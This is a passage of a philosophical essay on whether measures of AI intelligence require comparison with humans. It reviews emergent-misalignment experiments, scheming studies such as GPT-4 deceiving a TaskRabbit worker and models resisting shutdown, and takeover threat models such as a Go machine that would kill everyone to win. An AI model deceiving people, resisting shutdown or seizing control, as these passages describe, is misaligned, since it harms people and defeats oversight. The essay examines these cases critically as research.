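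Yudkowsky preferred the phrase "optimization process" partly because he expected some people to dismiss warnings about dangerous AI by saying that an AI is only mechanical and so not really intelligent. He answered that if the AI's outputs led to everyone's death, the person who said this would still be dead. In *Optimization* he called the notion of a powerful optimization process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale. Other writers on existential risk use "instrumental intelligence", the ability to find effective means to a given goal, for much the same purpose.

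LessWrong users later disagreed about whether "optimization process" was more neutral than "intelligence". Its supporters said that "intelligence" makes people think of something human-like, and that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. They thought "optimization process" avoided both problems.

Critics said that defining intelligence as success at goals introduced a different assumption, that the system has a fixed goal and pushes the outside world towards it. One of them described a program that designs aeroplane wings by trying a huge number of shapes in a simulator and keeping those with the best scores. This is powerful optimization, but only of a score inside the simulator. To change anything outside, the program would need a model of the real world and a goal that refers to real things, and the critic thought that people talking about "optimizers"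 took both for granted. The same critic pointed out that an agent might aim to disturb the world as little as possible, in which case a more intelligent agent would change less than a stupid one.

Defenders replied that the phrase covers many harmless processes, and that introducing a concept doesn't mean claiming that anything dangerous fits it. One also argued that a program with an accurate enough model could predict the consequences of its possible outputs, and that it would affect the real world if it chose an output based on those predictions.

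Both sides are partly right, because Yudkowsky's definition doesn't restrict what the preferences are about. They could rank readings in a simulator or events in the world. People make the assumption when they apply the phrase to a particular system and expect it to pursue a goal outside the computer.

When the economist Robin Hanson commented that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences, Yudkowsky replied that talk of preferences is justified only if it helps us predict what will happen. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't improve our predictions. But someone who plays chess against Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. By this standard, anyone who calls a language model a powerful optimization process, even to avoid the word "intelligence", needs evidence that some stable goal in the world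 predicts its outputs better than a simpler description does.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and Legg and Veness also call it non-anthropocentric in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The formula doesn't mention people, but someone has to choose the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, and this choice affects the scores. Choosing a reference machine is rather like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a programmer could describe the game in a few characters.

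Suppose a different reference machine swaps the program lengths of the two games above, so that the steady game takes 5 bits and the switching game takes 3. "Always up" now scores 0.031 and "alternate" scores 0.109, so their ranking reverses. This is a more serious problem than switching from metres to yards, which never changes which of two tables is longer.

Changing the machine alters each program length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, so mathematicians often ignore the choice of machine when they only want to measure complexity. But a weight halves with each bit added to the program length, so a difference of 10 bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

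Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much a policy's score can depend on the weights given to different worlds. In one of their examples, the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. If this world gets a weight of 0.999, any policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, while any policy that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other worlds.

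Leike and Hutter also proved a more general result. For any policy that a computer can follow, we can imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With enough weight on this world, the policy comes as close as we like to the highest possible score, even if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

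The choice of machine can also ruin an agent that uses such weights to make its own decisions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with prediction, where a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct itself. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it, and so never find out that it was wrong.

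One reply is that these examples use bizarre machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The two games give some support to this expectation, because the third policy, which adapts to the game, beats the other two under both sets of program lengths.

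However, nobody has found an agreed way to pick out the natural machines. Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. Markus Müller (not the Müller who wrote *Philosophy of AI*) tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require that a standard machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

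A person can choose a reference machine without knowing anything about people, so the definition still doesn't depend on a comparison with human thought. But the choice is arbitrary and affects how systems rank, which undermines the claim that the scale is objective. Such a ranking can't settle which of two systems is more intelligent, or whether a machine has overtaken us.

The score also has a practical problem, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter one eventually does, and no general method can determine which will run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct an orderly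 sequence that passed them all.

Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a large sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that can be calculated and also counts running time. Legg and Veness worked on approximating the score in 2011. Being able to estimate the score is a reasonable defence of the definition as theory, but a law couldn't use the exact score as a trigger, and an estimate would depend on the choice of sample and reference machine.

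### Which tasks count

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI, objects to defining intelligence without reference to humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence only has meaning relative to a range of tasks. For AI that is supposed to be general, he thinks the useful range is the tasks humans do, so researchers should compare such AI with human intelligence.

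Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He adjusts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the first is more intelligent. He doesn't want to measure skill alone, because a developer can raise it greatly through built-in knowledge or practice, and the system may still fail at anything new.

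*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Legg and Hutter give some credit for learning quickly, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But they reject definitions that require efficient use of computing resources. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

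Legg and Hutter could also answer Chollet that they do specify a range, which is everything a computer program can describe. People may not do especially well over that range. Much of the human brain handles information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. They say it is hard to know without experiments. Under their definition, someone would therefore still have to compare performance to show that a machine is "smarter than a human".

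But the range of all computable environments is an odd choice for policy, because the weights favour worlds with very short programs, and few people care how well a system does in most of them. Deep Blue's low score is harmless, but a program that only broke into the control systems of power stations could score just as badly for the same reason, and a government would want to know about it. Chollet is right that a useful measure has to say which tasks matter.

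It doesn't follow that the tasks must be ones people are good at. A regulator could list attacking power stations, designing toxins and manipulating share prices because success at them would do harm, without first finding out how well people perform them. Chollet's step from "some range" to "the human range" works if the aim is to build or recognise human-like general intelligence, but not everyone has that aim. He also wants the machines to start with knowledge similar to a person's. That makes the comparison of results fairer, but it goes some way towards comparing processes, because it concerns what a system contains before the test begins.

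### Results without a mechanism

In defining intelligence, Legg and Hutter avoid comparing how machines and humans work more thoroughly than critics who insist that machines don't think. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in a huge table, apparently without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine succeeded in a wide range of environments, they wouldn't care how it did so. They don't deny that machines could have understanding or consciousness, but these matter to them only if they affect measurable performance.

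The definition therefore also leaves open how the agent works, as Legg and Hutter intended. In their framework, the agent could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Two systems could get equal scores by entirely different methods, and an engineer who knew only the scores couldn't say why either one failed.

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a vastly intelligent AI on a disk, with sensors and a power supply but no way to act on anything outside. It can't steer the world, so it has no optimization power. Its Legg-Hutter score could still be very high, because the formula includes how well the same policy would do in environments where it could act. Deciding whether the disk was safe would require knowing what it was connected to, which belongs in a procedural description.

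## The case that the comparison does necessary work

An inspector who knew every operation of the program on that disk, and all of the disk's connections, might still be unable to predict what the program would do. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such predictions require concepts people developed for understanding one another, such as belief, character and deception. If they are right, anyone who stops using these words loses predictions that a list of operations can't provide. A separate argument uses the human brain as evidence of what machines could one day do.

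### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can explain anything that processes information at three levels. One of his examples was a shop till.

- The computational level is what the device works out, and why. A till adds up prices. Addition suits the purpose because, for example, a customer should pay the same in whatever order the cashier enters the goods.
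- The algorithmic level is how the device represents its inputs and which steps it takes. One till may store prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left. Another may use binary numbers.
- The implementation level is the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors.

A complete list of a neural network's multiplications rarely shows what method the network has learned. In the same way, someone could record the position of every cog in an old till and still not notice that it was adding.

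*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes research on small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks developed a general method that also works for new sums, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it for a while. The researchers could see all the networks' multiplications from the start, but they had to find the method before they could explain why a network that already contained it still got new sums wrong.

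This is a good reason to describe networks at a higher level than single multiplications, but not yet a reason to compare them with people. The phrase "a general method for clock arithmetic, with interference from stored answers" doesn't mention human thought, and a procedural description can include the method once somebody has found it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a case for mental words in particular. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

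- From the physical stance, we calculate what the circuits will do from their electrical state. This would take far too long during a game, but it is the right approach if the machine overheats.
- From the design stance, we assume that the program works as its designers intended and follow its rules through to a move.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and we look for its best move. If we leave our queen undefended, we should expect to lose it.

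Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance still worked and was quick. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, so he didn't need evidence that the computer works like a brain internally.

Dennett's argument therefore supports using mental words more than it supports comparing machines with people. When we take the intentional stance, we assume an ideally rational player. A human player may be tired, or may avoid an opening that once embarrassed her, but we don't expect either of a chess program. We normally use "wants" about people, but we can predict the loss of the queen without comparing the program's process with a person's.

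A technical detail can also be a better guide to a model's behavior than a description in mental terms. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner give an example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). GPT-3 processed "940" as one fragment of text but split "941" into "9" and "41", and such quirks largely explain why language models could struggle with long sums. Someone who assumed that the model "knows how to add" would have had no reason to expect trouble with one number and not the other.

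### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have some mental capacity because its operations can be described in simple, non-mental terms. A common example is the claim that a language model can't reason or understand because it only predicts the next word. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing cells.

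The inference also needs the premise that no system that works by predicting words could have the capacity, however its parts are organised. Millière and Buckner ask for evidence of this. They think that a model's design, size and training data often don't settle the question, and that researchers also have to study how trained models behave and process information.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that a critic who says a language model only predicts words could just as well say it only crunches numbers. Anyone who finds "it predicts words" more informative than "it crunches numbers" already accepts that a higher-level description can be useful, and needs a reason to stop at words.

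The phrase also leaves out part of the training. After training a chatbot's model on existing text, developers usually fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples or for a different objective. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same request. A second network learns to score answers as those people would, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The model still outputs one fragment at a time, but its parameters no longer come only from matching the next word in existing text.

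Claims about the limits of next-word prediction can be sound if they come with evidence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces some path-finding failures to a training method in which the network always sees the correct earlier steps of a route, even where it would have got them wrong itself. This can make the later steps so easy to guess that the network never learns to choose the first one. The limit applies to models trained with this method and doesn't support general claims about machines and thought.

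Avoiding the fallacy doesn't establish that any model reasons, either. McDermott's burden of proof still falls on whoever claims that it does.

### Denying an ability because it isn't human

Millière and Rathkopf warn against anthropocentric bias, which they describe as judging language models by human standards without good reason and refusing to accept that a real ability could take a non-human form. They draw on cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance. A student can pass an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject and fail because of nerves. For machines, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers often use this distinction to discount language models' successes but rarely to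 explain their failures.

One form of the bias is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one experiment, researchers asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. The second method often gave better results, so some of the wrong answers seem to reflect trouble with the question rather than the grammar.

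Too little computation can also hide an ability. An experimental model repeated its internal calculations a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" the higher probability. After more repetitions, it gave the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer.

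*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A model may assign higher probabilities to the right completions even when it can't answer in the required format. A child can fail the same test because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

The other form of the bias concerns successes. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to conclude from this difference alone that the network isn't really competent. A huge table of memorised sums is open to a better objection, which is that it couldn't handle a sum that wasn't in it. That objection is about how far the method generalises, so it would hold even if people also added by looking sums up in a table.

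Explanations that excuse a model's failure need testing too. In one puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles of this kind but did worse when researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which language models do badly without a tool. Researchers can test this reply by giving a model the tool. But if defenders could name a new obstacle after every failure, no result would count against the claim that a model is competent.

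Critics can also compare machines with an inflated idea of people, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar, where researchers might demand near-perfect accuracy from a network while dismissing a person's mistakes as slips.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought may be the only proper standard for language models, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. They agree that researchers probably have to start with human thought, but they want to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that a machine must satisfy. If we define an ability partly by the brain tissue that carries it out, a computer lacks it by definition and no experiment is relevant. They expect the research to lead eventually to new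 categories that fit machines better than human ones do.

On this view, the comparison with humans is a necessary starting point but may not be needed forever. This is close to Ibrahim and Cheng's "both-and" approach.

### Testing the word "persona"

Experiments on language models have tested unusually directly whether psychological words help with prediction. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humans, and others gave malicious advice. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

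They also ran controls, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code in an educational setting had this effect. The educational control is the best argument for psychological vocabulary. A teacher may have good reason to ask for a faulty program, but a programmer who gets one without warning has been let down. This difference is easy to describe by what the writer of the answer seems to intend, and hard to describe by listing faults in the code.

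In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on the wrong advice became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct advice. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

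To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal numbers down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these components "features" and try to interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. Out of 2.1 million features, the team picked 1,000 that had become more active after the fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one artificially to see how the model's answers changed.

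The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was also more active even when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, though the ordinary tests found no misalignment at that level.

That early warning is useful, but it would work equally well if Wang and colleagues had called the feature "number 10". To show that the psychological description matters, we need a case where researchers used it to predict something.

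Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come close to providing one. They fine-tuned four openly available models on bad medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were then misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 after training on good advice in the same fields. For each field, they read short explanations of the 200 features that had increased most, picked features related to things like deception, sarcasm and harmful characters, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. As a control, they tested 50 random features from the same pool in each of three models.

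| Model | Average highest misalignment rate, chosen features | Average highest misalignment rate, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, but the random ones almost never did. The size of a feature's increase, which researchers can measure without interpreting anything, did not predict the strength of its effect. The psychological descriptions therefore helped Vetter and colleagues find the features that caused misalignment.

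The term "persona" was also misleading in one respect, because the form of the training text evidently matters as well as the kind of character in it. The features were most active on web pages about villains and domination, so one might expect training on those pages to bring out the villain. When Vetter and colleagues tried this with pages written by people, misalignment stayed below 5 per cent, and the highest rate came from a model that was incoherent in about a third of its answers. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages raised the rate to about 10 per cent, with few incoherent answers.

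Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the best case for describing the training data instead. Before fine-tuning a model, they ran it on 822 ordinary user prompts and on the training prompts, and used its internal numbers to measure how far each user prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

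The answers were most evil for the prompts closest to the training data. The correlation between the scores and distance from the training data averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the scores always fall as the distance grows and 0 would mean no such trend. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and, for each model, the layer of the network that gave the best result, so individual answers are probably harder to predict.

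Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with two ways of prompting a model to be evil. They used four models and a larger set of prompts.

| What made the model "evil" | Average correlation with distance | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| An instruction to act evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

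If fine-tuning had simply given the models an evil character, we might expect the same pattern as with the instruction. On average the patterns were very different, although one model's correlation was nearly the same after fine-tuning (about −0.65) as with the instruction (−0.66). Li and colleagues also rewrote some training sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average, and the model's character doesn't explain that drop.

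The concept of a "persona" helped researchers find the features that control misalignment. It didn't predict which questions would get bad answers, whereas their distance from the training data did. These two results are compatible if "persona" means a pattern the model picked up from texts about certain kinds of people. We need human psychology to recognise such texts, but we don't need to claim that the model has a character or works internally as a villain does.

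The data-based account also uses human concepts. Li and colleagues measured distance with the model's internal numbers, so somebody who had only read the training data couldn't have made their predictions. They predicted "evilness", a word for human conduct. A regulator could replace it with a list of harmful recommendations, but someone would still have to decide what goes on the list.

### The ape-language experiments

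In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes human language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fear that research on AI "scheming" is repeating the ape researchers' mistakes. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". The evidence fitted the simpler explanation that Nim kept signing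 until he got the orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in many studies of scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by pretending to be blind. Reports often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of maths problems and shutting itself down, and reported that it sometimes "resisted" shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a model that wavers between two desserts because it was told to recommend one but also learned that the other is better, which nobody would see as a threat to humanity.

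They also object to the name "evaluation awareness" for the finding that models can often distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary conversations. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

They ask for a definite standard of evidence:

- Researchers should report how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions, with statistics, and not rely on striking examples.
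- Experiments should have control conditions that can rule out duller explanations, such as random error or following instructions.
- Researchers should say in advance what would count as scheming, and find out whether prompts, training or something else produces the behaviour.
- Mental words should match the evidence. "Deception", for example, requires that the system gives false information while also maintaining an accurate representation of the facts.

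Summerfield and colleagues demand better evidence, but they accept that mental words are sometimes reasonable and don't claim that scheming is impossible. They cite the emergent-misalignment study as an example of careful testing. They also admit that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because the abilities of AI systems are growing fast.

Some of the more modest explanations of a model's behaviour also use mental words. "The model followed its instructions" sounds more modest than "the model schemed", but we also say that people follow instructions. The modest version is better only if it predicts more, for instance that the harmful behaviour will disappear when researchers change the instructions. In that case the distinction matters a great deal, because if a system does harm only when instructed to, an operator can control it by restricting what people ask of it.

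Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the criticism to emergent misalignment. When they changed only how a language model judged one set of answers and where the cut-off lay, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material, such as a liking for unpopular music, and nearly 6 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 per cent after training on insecure code should therefore be compared with the rate after training on harmless material before anyone attributes it to malice in the training data.

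Gupta and colleagues allow human-like descriptions as long as the evidence fits the claim. They require less support for a claim about what a model does than for a claim about the internal mechanism that causes it. Experiments that strengthen or weaken a feature test the mechanism more directly than a transcript of alarming remarks does.

### Brains as an existence proof

The comparison with humans has another use, which doesn't depend on how we describe today's systems. Human brains are physical systems that can do science, make long-term plans and learn unfamiliar jobs, so the laws of physics must allow a physical system to do these things. People call this an existence proof, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible, as birds did for heavier-than-air flight.

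The argument compares machines with people on performance, citing people as a physical system that has already achieved the results in question. It doesn't need to compare processes, since a machine might get the same results in another way, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping. If the premises are true, they rule out the objection that mere matter could never do what people do.

To get from "some physical system" to "a computer", we must also assume that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain produces the results. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured something similar at Dartmouth. Someone who thinks these abilities depend on living tissue can accept the existence proof and reject this assumption.

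Even with that step, the argument doesn't show that neural networks are the right method, what a successful machine would cost, or when anyone will build one. Birds, for example, had been flying for more than a hundred million years before the Wright brothers took off in 1903.

The brain also doesn't show that machines could surpass people, because it is only an example of what brains can do. People who expect machines to go further need other reasons. They might point out that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a company can add more computers.

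Once machines have an ability, the human brain is no longer needed as evidence that a machine can have it. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol proved that a machine could play Go at that level. The brain also can't serve as proof for an ability that no person has, such as checking a billion molecules in an afternoon.

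## Whether the argument for existential risk needs human-like intelligence

An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or another catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Warnings that AI poses such a risk often start from the idea of machines more intelligent than people. That sounds like a comparison with humans, but it isn't obvious what kind it is or whether the danger depends on it.

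### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

The first premise goes back at least to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon overtake us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good gave a reason in 1965 to expect machines to overtake us. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed everyone at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

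The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. Bostrom thought that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake, were roughly independent, like positions along two perpendicular axes of a graph. For example, a highly intelligent machine could aim only to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument needs this premise because a superintelligent machine that was certain to act ethically would presumably leave us alive.

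Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise, a superintelligent machine is one that far surpasses people in virtually every field. They call this general intelligence and take it to include the ability to reflect on goals. In the second, intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given goal, or instrumental intelligence, which is also what Legg and Hutter tried to measure.

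The first premise also compares machines with people in two ways. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well it performs compared with people, and he leaves open how the machine works and whether it is conscious. The claim that people couldn't control it compares its power with theirs. Better performance doesn't guarantee more power, since chess programs beat people at chess without gaining any power over them.

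### Trying each meaning in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine able to reflect on its goals could still have any goal at all. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, because people revise their goals after reflection. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. They ask why a machine that surpassed us in everything else would never do the same.

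Müller and Cannon's objection does not refute Bostrom's thesis that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Some people change their goals, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent must, and some very clever people have pursued terrible goals for decades. Müller and Cannon would also need a reason to expect that reflection leads agents away from harmful goals.

Suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs such as AlphaGo are already superhuman at finding good moves, and they don't threaten anyone's survival. To explain how such a program could become a threat, Müller and Cannon discuss a chess machine imagined by Stephen Omohundro, whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. The machine works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would all help. It might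 then study its opponents' psychology and conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to achieve its goal. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal.

To get this far, a machine that considered only moves on a board would have to widen its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could change frames as the general does would have general intelligence after all, so it should also be able to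 question its final goal.

They then imagine a Go machine far beyond AlphaGo. For the standard argument to work, they say, the machine must have access to some thoughts and not to others. They list four of the first kind and ten of the second, including these:

| Accessible to the machine | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent with money from a bank robbery. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
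| I can't win if someone switches me off. | Stabbing a person hurts her, so I should avoid it if all else is equal. |
| The more of the world I control, the better my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Killing everyone would make me more likely to win. | Some goals are better than others. |

Müller and Cannon think any line between the two columns would be arbitrary. They doubt that any notion of intelligence is broad enough to include the left column and narrow enough to exclude the right, and conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI. They add that they could be wrong, and that a purely instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

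### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He argues that when the paperclip machine widens its frame, it does so to make more paperclips. He struggles to think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep a bizarre goal. Häggström takes them in turn:

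- The agent is unable to reflect on its goals. He rules this out, because a superintelligent agent by definition surpasses people in virtually every field, including ethics.
- It is able to reflect but doesn't. He expects a superintelligent agent to think hard about its intermediate goals, since it has to choose effective ones. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goal, which may depend on its design.
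- It reflects but doesn't revise its final goal. He thinks this is what would normally happen.
- It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rules this out too, because by an AI's "goal" he means whatever it acts to achieve.

His case for the third possibility starts with a paperclip machine that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips it would make under each. It will usually make more if it keeps its present goal, so it keeps that goal.

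Häggström allows exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI can read the machine's code and orders the machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström answers the two columns by arguing that "accessible" is ambiguous. A statement is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Greater intelligence can make a statement less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a very intelligent machine won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

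Müller and Cannon's full list of thoughts includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström thinks the Go machine could certainly consider this claim. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and the machine will reject it because it is intelligent. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well accept the claim, but accepting it gives the machine no reason to spare anyone.

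This distinction between knowing something and caring about it is the best part of the reply. A machine that planned to bribe people would have to predict their reactions, so it might well contain the information that people think bribery dishonourable, and it could use that information to choose whom to bribe. The line between the columns is then less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest, because the thoughts on the left are about what would help to win a game, while those on the right mostly judge actions and goals by some other standard.

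### Does the machine need every human ability?

Häggström assumes that a superintelligent AI has all the meaningful cognitive abilities that people have. He uses this assumption to rule out the first possibility and to argue that moral statements are weakly accessible. This is a very demanding comparison of performance, since a machine could be extremely dangerous and still be very bad at judging poetry.

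He needs the assumption about every human ability to answer Müller and Cannon on their own terms, because they use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But the danger he describes doesn't depend on it. A Go machine that can't consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile is, if anything, less likely to give up that goal. To be dangerous, it needs only the abilities that help it win by harmful means, such as predicting what people will do and getting round their attempts to stop it. He could therefore compare the machine's power with people's instead of making the assumption.

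Müller and Cannon could reply that no machine would have those abilities without also being able to question its goals, but people are their only example of these abilities occurring together. They also mention a theoretical counterexample, Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward in a vast range of environments but, as they note, cannot revise its reward function. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, so it shows only that broad ability and a fixed goal are compatible in theory.

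*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis is highly unrealistic in separating intelligence from values. Intelligence evolved to meet an organism's needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Extending this claim to machines requires comparing how they develop with how animals evolved, since their histories differ. Even if the claim is true of machines, it doesn't establish which values they would have. For example, a system that developed in a contest for advertising revenue might have values suited to winning that contest.

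Häggström also compares AI and human thought processes once, when he wonders how often a superintelligent AI would reflect on its final goal. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, so perhaps a more intelligent machine would do it even more often. He admits this is anthropomorphic and a wild extrapolation. His own case doesn't rest on the comparison, which favours his opponents.

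### If there are moral truths

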